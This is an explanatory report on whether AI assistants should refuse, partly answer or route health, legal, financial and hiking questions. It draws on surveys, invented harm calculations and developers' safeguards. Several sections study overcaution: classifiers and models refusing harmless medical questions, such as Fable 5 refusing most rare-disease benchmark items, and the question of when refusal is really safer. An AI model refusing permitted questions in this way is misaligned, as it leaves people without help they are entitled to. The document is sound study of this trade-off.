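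It is much easier to tell true answers from false ones on average than to notice that one dose is wrong. In a survey by KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Regular users may have learned to spot mistakes, or they may just have become comfortable with the product, so their confidence doesn't settle whether they can tell. The premise would be more accurate as "users cannot reliably tell".

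People act on the answers, often by checking them. eMarketer's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* covers a survey in which 81% of users took some action afterwards. Of that group, 42% looked for more information and 40% consulted a healthcare provider. Worryingly, 18% changed how they took their medication, which is about 15% of all users surveyed. Some of them may have been correcting a mistake, but the survey question did not separate good changes from bad ones.

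The most serious consequence of acting on AI health advice may be a skipped visit to the doctor, though skipping it does harm only if the person needed it. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey, carried out with Gallup, in which 14% of recent AI health users had not seen a provider they would otherwise have seen. In another survey, by the insurance marketplace eHealth, 37% said that AI advice led them not to get care, according to eMarketer's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care*. The gap probably reflects the wording of the questions and who answered them. West Health's figure deserves more weight because it comes from a nationally representative sample of 5,660 adults.

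How serious the harm could be depends on the question. A fall, an overdose or a lost pension can be irreversible, but people mostly ask about everyday matters. In West Health's survey, 59% of recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise, 58% about physical symptoms and 46% about side effects. A rule restricting all health answers would therefore include many harmless ones. A narrower rule would miss some dangerous cases, because the danger isn't always visible beforehand. The man who poisoned himself with bromide, for example, was at first interested in eating less salt.

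### The case against limits

R Street argues that people should have access to personalised medical, legal and financial advice at almost no cost, and that courts can deal with actual harm. *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI* (2026), from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, another free-market group, objects that S7263 would cut users off from valuable information they would not otherwise have. R Street also quotes the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a civil-liberties organisation, which wants any government limit on expressive uses of AI to restrict as little expression as necessary.

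Developers have been less direct. R Street recounts that when reports claimed a change to ChatGPT's terms had restricted health and legal advice, OpenAI replied that "model behavior remains unchanged". Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other firms lobbied against a bill that required only a warning about possible errors, Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November 2026, calling it too inflexible. A company that opposes one bill may still accept other limits, and OpenAI already instructs its models not to give definitive professional advice.

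The argument against limits also has five premises:

1. Many people have no professional they can afford or reach.
2. What they would use instead of the assistant is often worse.
3. Adults may take informed risks.
4. Models improve faster than rules.
5. Users can move to a model without the limit.

A large minority of users lack access to a professional. West Health found that 14% of recent AI health users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they could not reach a doctor or other provider. Cost was a reason for 32% of those earning under $24,000 a year and for 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites KFF polling in which 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

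Yet the typical user has a doctor. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. In West Health's survey, 84% of users still saw a provider. A limit would therefore mostly affect people who have an alternative, though they would lose the least from it.

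Access also varies with the time of day. West Health found that 42% of users had wanted help outside normal hours, when even a well-insured patient may have nobody to ask. Pharmacy Business reported that 15% of people in a March 2026 survey analysed by King's College London had consulted a chatbot instead of arranging a GP appointment. Seeing a GP is free in Britain, so cost cannot be the whole explanation there.

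GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) summarises a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that treats patients' reliance on chatbots as a sign that healthcare systems are failing to provide access. Someone who favours limits can agree and ask for more clinics instead of an untested substitute. But new clinics may take years to open, and patients would lose the chatbot's help immediately.

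The premise that people would turn to worse substitutes has some support from clinicians. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, calls AI "a better entry portal into web search" in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). Other people would turn to social media. KFF found that 31% of US adults, and 40% of those with incomes of $40,000 or less, use it for health information at least monthly. Only 36% of people who get health information there usually check it with a doctor.

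The trial by Bean and colleagues points the other way, since its web searchers did no worse than its chatbot users, but chatbots have improved since 2024. Web search has also changed. Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers found in April 2025 that nearly eight in ten US adults were likely to look up a health question online, and nearly two-thirds of those had seen AI-generated answers. If ChatGPT refuses a question and the user types it into Google, they may get another model's answer.

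### Informed risks and who takes them

Some people would reject a limit even if it reduced harm. R Street calls broad restrictions on health information paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. It suggests that lawmakers could instead require users to give special consent before using AI for personalised medicine without a doctor.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* contains an example similar to the case of the walker in the mountain hut. If a man is about to cross a bridge that everyone else knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

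Chatbot users fall somewhere between these cases. They may know that assistants make mistakes without knowing that a particular dose they are given is wrong. They can still give informed consent, though a supporter of limits might disagree, because surgical patients also consent without knowing whether their own operation will go wrong. But a surgeon can usually give patients a rough idea of the odds, which chatbot users seldom get. Many users also don't know what recourse they have if things go wrong, as the Yonder/FCA survey found for investment advice.

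Consent would be better informed if developers published error rates for particular kinds of question, such as children's doses or symptoms that might be an emergency. Ticking a box before the first conversation would tell users almost nothing. Consent is also a poor defence when someone else bears the risk. The parent who trusts the dose and the walker who chooses the path are accepting risks for the feverish child and the ten-year-old, who had no say.

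### Faster models and other models

Rules can go out of date quickly. Current models score far higher on HealthBench than GPT-4o did, so legislators who ban a type of answer because of older results could forbid answers that newer models get right.

But a rule can set a standard instead of banning a type of answer. For example, a regulator could set a maximum rate of missed emergencies on a test that developers have not seen, and a model that improved enough would pass. Rapid progress is therefore a good argument against fixed bans but a weak one against limits in general. Progress also does not remove the present risk, since the lowest severe-harm rate that Klaus and MacCarthy report is for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model.

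Users who dislike one assistant's limits can look for another. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested chatbots' responses to users with suicidal thoughts who turned down a suggestion to seek outside help. The share of later replies that repeated the suggestion ranged from 2.6% to 99.9% across chatbots. A law covering every commercial assistant would reduce such differences, although people could still download a model and run it themselves. Most users probably would not go to that trouble, and a limit can do some good even if a few people avoid it.

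Competition is another problem for voluntary limits. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. A developer whose assistant refuses more often may lose customers to one whose assistant guesses. This favours a common rule over leaving each company to decide. But the competitive pressure may be modest, because refusals did not significantly lower participants' overall opinion of the system.

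### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose that an assistant's answer to some question harms 5% of the people who receive it. If the assistant refuses instead, some people see a professional, some search the web and some do nothing. Seeing a professional harms 1% of them, searching harms 8% and doing nothing harms 10%. All these figures are invented, as are the shares of people who take each course:

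| After a refusal | Rate of harm | Share, few see a professional | Contribution to harm | Share, most see a professional | Contribution to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a professional | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 70% | 0.7% |
| Search the web | 8% | 50% | 4.0% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Do nothing | 10% | 20% | 2.0% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Total | | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 3.3% |

Each contribution is the share of people multiplied by the rate of harm. If few people see a professional, refusing harms 6.3% of people, more than answering would. If most do, refusing harms 3.3%. The assistant's accuracy and the quality of the doctors and websites are the same in both cases.

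The two sides disagree mainly about what a person does when the assistant will not answer, so they could agree on every rate of harm in the table and still reach opposite conclusions. Ruani's statement that refusal would sometimes be safer is easiest to accept if the user then sees a dietitian or a doctor. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance assumes that users would otherwise lack the information. The argument from autonomy is an exception, because someone who thinks adults have a right to the answer could oppose the refusal even at 3.3%.

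It is possible to work out where the balance tips. Suppose that the people who do not see a professional always divide between searching and doing nothing in the ratio 50 to 20, as in the first case. On average, 8.57% of them come to harm. If *p* is the share who see a professional, the refusal and the answer do equal harm when:

*p* × 1% + (1 − *p*) × 8.57% = 5%

This gives a *p* of about 47%, so a refusal does less harm than the answer only if more than that share of people then see a professional. If a better model reduced the harm from answers to 3%, the share would have to exceed 74%. Better models therefore make refusals harder to justify, provided that they reduce harm to users and don't just raise test scores.

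A limit can also reduce average harm while increasing harm to some people. For example, two groups of equal size, one with easy access to professionals and one without, might respond to a refusal as in the two cases above. The refusal would lower harm from 5% to 3.3% in the first group and raise it from 5% to 6.3% in the second. Overall harm would fall slightly, to 4.8%, so a regulator looking only at that figure would approve the refusal. But it would leave people with poor access, the group the access argument is about, worse off.

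The calculation is crude. It counts a rash and a death as one harm each, and it compares a full answer only with a refusal. It also assumes that people who see a professional have the same problems as those who do nothing, although people with alarming symptoms are probably more likely to seek care.

### What people do after a refusal

No study seems to have measured the shares in that table for real users. The closest evidence comes from mental health. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

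The users responded in different ways. One was angry at first but later decided ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He considered himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me". A third switched to Gemini. A man who was told to see a doctor felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see one.

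Six people are too few to show how common each response is, and people who volunteer for such interviews may have unusually strong feelings about refusals. The interviews do show that switching to another model is a real substitute, which the calculation leaves out. They also suggest that access to care affects whether a referral works, as the first man's good luck illustrates. The professionals generally supported referrals, though one compared giving only a crisis number to the AI hanging up.

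Assistants rarely find out which substitute is available. In the tests of responses to suicidal users, 8,818 replies urged the user to seek outside help, but only 173 of those (2%) asked what might make that difficult. The answer matters because a person who cannot afford a therapist needs different help from one who is nervous about calling.

Surveys of people who did get an answer provide some indirect evidence about the effects of refusal. The 14% in West Health's survey who skipped seeing a provider might have gone if the assistant had refused to answer. But in the eHealth survey, 30% said that AI advice had led them to get care, and some of those visits might not have happened if the assistant had refused. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, or how many of the visits gained or lost would have been necessary. Gallup considers it an open question when AI can appropriately replace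 a visit.

Both sides now have to guess what users do after getting an answer or a referral, but a developer could find out much more with little effort. For low-risk questions, it could randomly give consenting users one or the other and ask them a few days later what they did. Such a trial would be unethical for a possible stroke, but it could show how many people with a mild rash call a pharmacist, search the web or forget about it.

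### When doing nothing is safe

The harm from doing nothing differs greatly between the three domains. A hiker who cannot get a route can stay at home. In the first case of the invented example, changing the harm from doing nothing from 10% to zero reduces the harm of refusing from 6.3% to 4.3%, below the 5% harm of answering. A limit on precise mountain routes is therefore easier to justify than one on health advice, provided that enough hikers cancel their trip or call a ranger. If hikers follow Google Maps instead, the limit may achieve nothing.

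This applies only before the walk. Someone already at the hut at two in the afternoon, with a child and a bad knee, cannot cancel the descent. If they do nothing, they stay where they are, which is safe at a hut with a warden and beds but may be dangerous on an open ridge. An assistant can therefore be right to refuse a request for the quickest way down before the walk and to answer the same request in an emergency, when the best answer may be to stay put and call for rescue.

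Pension decisions can often wait. The 58-year-old who leaves a final-salary pension alone for a month still has the pension, so an assistant that refuses to give a personal recommendation to transfer does little harm. The refusal also prevents less harm than it might, because British savers with larger pensions must take professional advice before transferring anyway. Debt is more urgent, because someone who owes £3,000 on a credit card at 25% loses about £62 in interest for each month they delay. A refusal that leads them to put off the problem therefore costs them money.

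An illness may get better or worse while the person waits, and the person often cannot tell which will happen. Doing nothing is usually fine for a mild cold but could be fatal for the student with the sudden, severe headache. For that student, a refusal that does not mention the emergency department would be worse than a clumsy answer that does. If the parent of a feverish child can reach a pharmacist by phone at three in the morning, a refusal delays them by only a few minutes. If nobody answers, the parent may guess the dose from a bottle whose strength they have not checked.

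## Refusing, answering in part and routing

A developer that wants its assistant to refuse some questions and answer others needs a way to tell them apart. This usually combines a written policy, training on examples, a classifier that scores each query, a rule for handling high scores, and checks on the reply. Any of these can cause a refusal, and the user usually can't tell which one did.

### From a written rule to a blocked reply

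OpenAI sorts safety-related requests into categories, such as wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy, and writes a policy for each that defines which answers are acceptable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains its assistant to follow these policies. OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to a user's message and gives both to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A second model discards replies that break the policy. OpenAI then removes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the assistant on them, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in the message.

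Training can also teach a model to admit that it lacks the facts. To train a question-answering system for banks, *FinRAG-12B* (2026) paired questions from real banking conversations with documents on the right topic that did not contain the answer. These 17,795 examples made up 22% of the training data, and the correct reply to each was "I don't know". This kind of refusal suits the hiker better than one based on danger. An assistant with similar training on mountain questions might learn that a guidebook page about the east path doesn't show whether the bridge is still standing.

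A classifier is a separate and usually smaller model that reads a query, a reply or both and estimates whether the text falls in a restricted area. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company rebuilt one for Claude Fable 5, a model that could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Staff rewrote a list of rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally flagged harmful content and research with both harmful and harmless uses.

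The developer also chooses a threshold, the score above which the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more dangerous queries but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately leaves a "safety margin" by blocking some queries that are very likely harmless. A better classifier can reduce both missed dangerous queries and blocked harmless ones, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

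Above the threshold, the system can refuse, give a partial answer or pass the query to another model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in Claude's apps Fable 5.2 passes flagged biology queries to an older model, Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity queries to the still older Opus 4.8.

Other checks apply to the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway. Another system scans certain conversations and blocks disallowed output, and a third looks for patterns across conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cybersecurity checks hinder some harmless users, who can retry their question on a less capable model.

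Many of these mechanisms were built to stop people with bad intentions and are poorly suited to the parent's question, "How much paracetamol for a child of 14 kg?" A classifier that sees only the query cannot determine whether the assistant will give the right dose, so catching a wrong one requires checking the reply. The classifier can still recognise the topic and some signs of danger, such as a child who is hard to wake, and that may be enough to trigger a question or a warning.

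### Rewarding the answer instead of judging the request

Until 2025, OpenAI mainly trained its models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that this decision can easily change with the wording. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when the question began by asking plainly how to light the charge from a distance, although both versions asked for the same information.

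Their alternative, safe-completion training, gives the model three options. It can answer in full, give general guidance without the operational detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out replies and the training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Two scoring models rate each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is the product:

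*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's underlying goal in another way. The invented scores below show what the formula encourages.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly full answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
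| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

OpenAI multiplies the two scores, so a reply has to do reasonably well on both. If OpenAI added them, the dangerous answer would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, and the model would learn little about the difference.

At the same time, OpenAI changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking instructions for something illegal to whether the reply would make harm materially easier. For example, the assistant may now describe in general terms how car thieves work, but it should still refuse someone who has announced an intention to hurt people.

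Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment, comparing two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because the two models differ in many other ways. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's for requests with unclear intent and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of them posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

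Those grades came from another model. For 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, three to five people also compared each pair of replies without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

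The human ratings are more persuasive evidence of helpfulness than the automatic grader's scores. The grader gave bare refusals a 1 on a scale from 1 to 4, so a method designed to replace them was almost certain to score higher. OpenAI ran all the tests itself. In the controlled experiment, the new method did slightly worse on malicious requests about wrongdoing.

A bigger limitation for outdoor travel, health and finance is that the prompts concerned wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and private data. Leaving out operational detail usually makes replies to such prompts safer, but a reply about children's paracetamol often needs that detail to be safe. If a developer used the same reward with a policy that treated every figure in millilitres as a risk, the model would learn to leave out the dose volume.

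The formula could still work if the developer defined safety differently for each subject. A reply about a dose should lose safety points if it omits the strength of the liquid, a reply about a route if it presents an unchecked path as open, and a reply about a pension if it recommends a transfer without asking whether the saver has a partner. Yuan and colleagues did not test anything like this, so their results are encouraging for partial answers in general but do not show that a partial answer about a dose is safer than a complete one.

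### When most flags are false

In this invented example, an assistant receives a million queries, 1% of which would be dangerous to answer in full. It uses what sounds like a good classifier, which catches 95% of the dangerous queries and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
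| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged queries, or 16%, are dangerous. The classifier rarely flags a harmless query, but there are 99 harmless queries for every dangerous one, so it flags about five harmless queries for each dangerous one it catches. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

As dangerous queries become rarer, a smaller share of flags is correct. If only 0.1% of queries were dangerous, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. The share can be even lower for checks on replies. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and forecast that about 0.02% of the model's replies would break the company's rules on mental health. At that rate, a million replies would include 200 bad ones. A checker with the error rates in the table would catch 190 of them and also flag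 49,990 acceptable replies. If a system blocked every flagged reply, more than 99% of the blocked replies would be acceptable.

A more selective classifier helps a great deal. After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer queries to the weaker model. If the developer in the example cut its false flags by the same proportion and still caught 95% of the dangerous queries, it would have 7,425 false flags, and 56% of all flags would be correct.

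The system's response to a flag matters as much as the classifier. Refusing all 59,000 flagged queries would leave 49,500 people without an answer they could safely have had. If a partial answer gives them 70% of the value of a full one, giving partial answers instead would reduce their combined loss to the equivalent of 14,850 full answers.

Partial answers may also let some harm through. Suppose that refusing prevents all the harm from the 9,500 dangerous queries, while partial answers prevent nine-tenths of it and leave 950 harmful cases. Partial answers are still better unless each harmful case does more harm than about 36 lost answers (34,650 ÷ 950). With the better classifier, which raises only 7,425 false flags, that threshold drops to between five and six. Refusals therefore become easier to justify as the classifier improves, because it wrongly flags fewer people, though a better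 model makes them harder to justify.

This helps to explain why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. One successful biological attack could do more harm than millions of lost answers, so even a very high ratio of false flags to true ones might be acceptable. Most health questions are different, because the worst outcome usually affects one person. The assumption that a refusal prevents all the harm is also far too optimistic for health questions, because the student with the sudden headache still has it after a refusal. For flagged queries like this, a partial answer can be better than a refusal in both harmless and dangerous cases.

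### How often assistants refuse

Most models now rarely refuse health questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 replies per language. Gemini 3 Flash never refused, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and the older GPT-4o 0.44%. Of GPT-4o's roughly 16 refusals, 14 were to questions in Swahili or Zulu, where it refused 1.5% and 2% of the time respectively. It refused none of the English or German questions. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern is unfortunate if Swahili and Zulu speakers are also less likely to have a doctor nearby.

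Fable 5 was the great exception. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, compared it with GPT-5 and two older Claude models. The share of questions each model refused on four text benchmarks was:

| Benchmark | Questions | Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
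| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's refusals were not due to a lack of knowledge, as it was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered. Most of the MedQA questions it refused were about basic science, such as how an antibody or a drug receptor works. These are closer to what a weapons researcher might ask than questions about a patient's symptoms are. Its behaviour on RareBench was harder to explain. It refused nearly all the inherited metabolic diseases of childhood but answered many cases of adult autoimmune disease. In the same part of the test, it answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third. Removing the medical role-play from the prompt changed the outcome for only 9% of the refused cases.

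The classifiers probably caused most of this. Anthropic had reported in June that the model itself very rarely over-refused in the areas its usage policy covers. People using Claude's own app should have fared better than the researchers, because the app passes a flagged question to another model. Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the API through which businesses build on a model, found no sign of this hand-over in 1,945 refusals. Anthropic now tells API customers that they must set it up themselves.

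Fable 5 refused or got wrong 258 of the MedQA questions. The other three models all answered 215 of those correctly, including Opus 4.8, the weaker model that took over flagged questions in the app at the time. Users would have lost almost nothing if those questions had been passed to Opus 4.8, whereas a refusal left them without an answer.

Other testers saw the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another tester, found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Anthropic had put the rate in ordinary use at under 5% of sessions. That average is not a good estimate for someone who mostly asks about health, because their questions would set off a biology classifier much more often than a programmer's would.

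Anthropic's August update was meant to help people with everyday health questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means, that had triggered a safeguard against biological weapons. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test from the same month, found that Fable 5 refused only 3 of 610 mental health conversations, all three about dementia and related diseases. Opus 5 refused 10, mainly questions about psychiatric medicines and requests from clinicians about patient care. The other models tested refused none. In September, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers on the next version, Fable 5.1, would still block some harmless uses out of caution, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch.

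There seems to be no published figure for how often assistants wrongly refuse ordinary questions about money. When Which? tested assistants on 15 financial questions, the faults it described were errors and omissions. This suggests that over-refusal is not the main problem in finance, but 15 questions are too few to be sure.

A low refusal rate can be a bad sign. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models with false medical evidence and found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers, even to potentially hazardous questions. The false evidence often misled the models. They should have refused some of those questions, or at least challenged the evidence.

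Training a model to refuse harmful requests sometimes makes it refuse more harmless ones too. In tests of computer-security requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. A model can also improve on both counts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats. Astra can apply a stricter boundary to users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, so OpenAI doesn't have to restrict everyone as tightly.

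The wording of a refusal matters more when many of the people who receive it did nothing wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the replies. Most of the models justified their refusals on moral grounds, calling the request harmful or wrong, rather than citing a company rule or their own limits. That may suit someone asking for help with a crime, but a parent whose question about a dose set off a classifier by mistake would reasonably feel accused. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users found short refusals more frustrating than replies that explained the refusal or offered a safe alternative.

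### Where a question can go instead

OpenAI and Anthropic both send some messages to a different model. Anthropic sends flagged biology questions to a model with less biology knowledge, so that an attacker gets less help, while OpenAI sends sensitive conversations to a model that should handle them better.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI promised to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Users reacted strongly once tests of the system began. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system decides message by message whether to switch models, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that users who do not ask may never notice the switch. It added that OpenAI had first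 presented the system as a safeguard for "acute distress" but was now applying it to any sensitive or emotional topic.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company had switched by October to sending such conversations to GPT-5 Instant because that model could help more quickly. This applied if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. Someone in distress may not wait for a slower model, even one that may reason better.

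Routing one message at a time would miss the drift in the pension conversation. OpenAI has partly addressed this for self-harm and violence by giving Astra a summary of safety signals from across a user's conversations. A similar record for money could include the user's mentions of a final-salary pension, a mortgage and a wish for cash, and prompt the assistant to mention the advice requirement before saying anything encouraging.

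An assistant can also route questions to specialist tools. For a child's dose, it could ask for the weight and the strength on the bottle, pass both to a calculator based on an official formulary (a reference work on medicines and their doses), and report the result. The developer can test the calculator on every plausible weight and every strength on sale, which nobody can do for free text. The model still has to pass on the right numbers. If the parent of a 14 kg child types "31", the weight in pounds, and the assistant treats it as kilograms, the calculator will give a dose of 465 mg instead of 210 mg. The assistant should therefore repeat the weight and its unit before giving the answer.

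Tools replace a model's memory and arithmetic well, so they help most where those are the weak point, as with doses, and much less where the difficulty is finding out about the person. A map service can rule out routes that involve climbing, and a pension calculator can work out when the money would run out, but neither tool has information about what shoes the walker is wearing or whether the saver has a partner.

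Routing someone to an emergency line is easy to get wrong, even though it looks simple. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, for example, some replies gave foreign phone numbers. A developer can avoid this by storing the numbers for each country and having the system insert the right one, instead of relying on the model to generate it. The number should also come first in the reply, because a person with chest pain may not read the whole reply.

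Referral to a professional is the most common kind of routing and often the least useful, because most people could have thought of seeing a doctor themselves. A good referral would name the kind of professional to contact, give a deadline and prepare the user for the conversation. For the parent at three in the morning, the assistant could suggest an all-night pharmacy or a nurse's phone line and write out the child's weight, the product, its strength and the time of the last dose for the parent to read aloud.

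Whether people follow such referrals is largely unknown. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. That result covers only what ChatGPT wrote, and no published study seems to show how many of those people then called anyone. Tang and colleagues interviewed a few users, but their reactions varied too much to settle the question. OpenAI could learn something with little effort by counting how often users tap a phone number in a reply, though a tap doesn't always lead to a completed call, and the company would have to handle such data with great care.

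### Rules for customers and rules for the chatbot

In the autumn of 2025, many people came to believe that OpenAI had banned ChatGPT from giving medical and legal advice. Storyboard18's *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice* traces the rumour to a widely shared post on X, since deleted, about the usage policy of 29 October. *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions* (Kanchwala, 2025) recounts that some reports included financial advice in the supposed ban. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that the reports were "not true" and that the terms on this point were not new. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*, OpenAI explained in its change log that it had updated the policy because it wanted one set of policies for all its products.

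The *Model Spec* is a better guide to what ChatGPT will write than the usage policy, which does not retrain the model. Anyone who read the policy's clause on tailored advice as a description of ChatGPT would understandably, but mistakenly, expect it to stop answering. Bloomberg Government noted in November 2025 that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and *HealMed* later found that GPT-5.4 almost never refused a medical question.

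Anthropic has made the same distinction more explicit over time. In 2024, *Updating our usage policy* introduced special requirements for high-risk uses, including products built through the API that affect healthcare decisions or legal guidance. A year later, *Usage policy update* clarified that these requirements apply when the model's output goes to consumers, not when one business serves another. For example, the rules on human review and disclosure apply if an insurer offers customers a Claude tool that recommends policies, but no special review is necessary if its own analysts use Claude to compare policies. The law firm Baker Donelson sees the OpenAI and Anthropic policies as similar in their emphasis on human oversight.

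By contrast, Anthropic's instructions to the model itself discourage needless caution. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, a much broader document than the rules for its biology classifier, says that unhelpful caution has real downsides and isn't a safe default. It counts refusals over unlikely harms, needless caveats and unrequested moralising as faults. Five months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost everything to do with biology. This is compatible with the constitution, which shapes what Claude tries to write, while the classifier determines whether Claude can answer at all. But it meant the constitution did little to help someone who wanted a lab result explained.

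Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI resembles the other companies' rules for customers. It forbids automated decisions without human supervision if they materially harm people's rights in areas such as healthcare, finance and insurance. In its terms of service, Google also tells users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice, but Gemini still answers questions on these subjects, as it did in the Which? test.

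All three companies therefore place their firmest limits on businesses and give their own chatbots more freedom. This makes some sense because a company that sells a pension tool invites people to rely on it for pensions, but it looks odd to the saver. A bank that builds a tool on Claude to recommend investments must have a qualified person check each recommendation before the customer sees it, yet the same customer can ask the same question in Claude's own app and get an unchecked answer.

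## Warnings and disclaimers

An unchecked answer can still come with a caution. For a developer this is the cheapest kind of limit, because it withholds nothing. Cautions take at least four forms, shown here for the walker at the mountain hut who asks for the fastest way down today:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "I'm an AI, not a mountain guide, and I can make mistakes." |
| Warning | "The east path crosses a stream on a footbridge, and last night's rain may have damaged it." |
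| Stated uncertainty | "I'm fairly sure the east path is the shortest way, but two hours ten is a guess." |
| Question back | "What time is it now, and who is walking with you?" |

The disclaimer is so general that it would be equally true under a recipe. The warning is about the path, while the stated uncertainty is about the answer, and an assistant may need one without the other. An assistant that is certain Świnicka Ławka is a climbers' ledge has good reason to warn a walker about it, but it doesn't need to give a warning when it is unsure what the hut serves for lunch. Only asking the question can improve the answer, because the walker's reply ("two o'clock, and my daughter is ten") may rule out the route.

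Advice to ask the warden or see a doctor is a form of routing, but some researchers count it as a disclaimer, which greatly changes their results.

### The fall from 26% to under 1%

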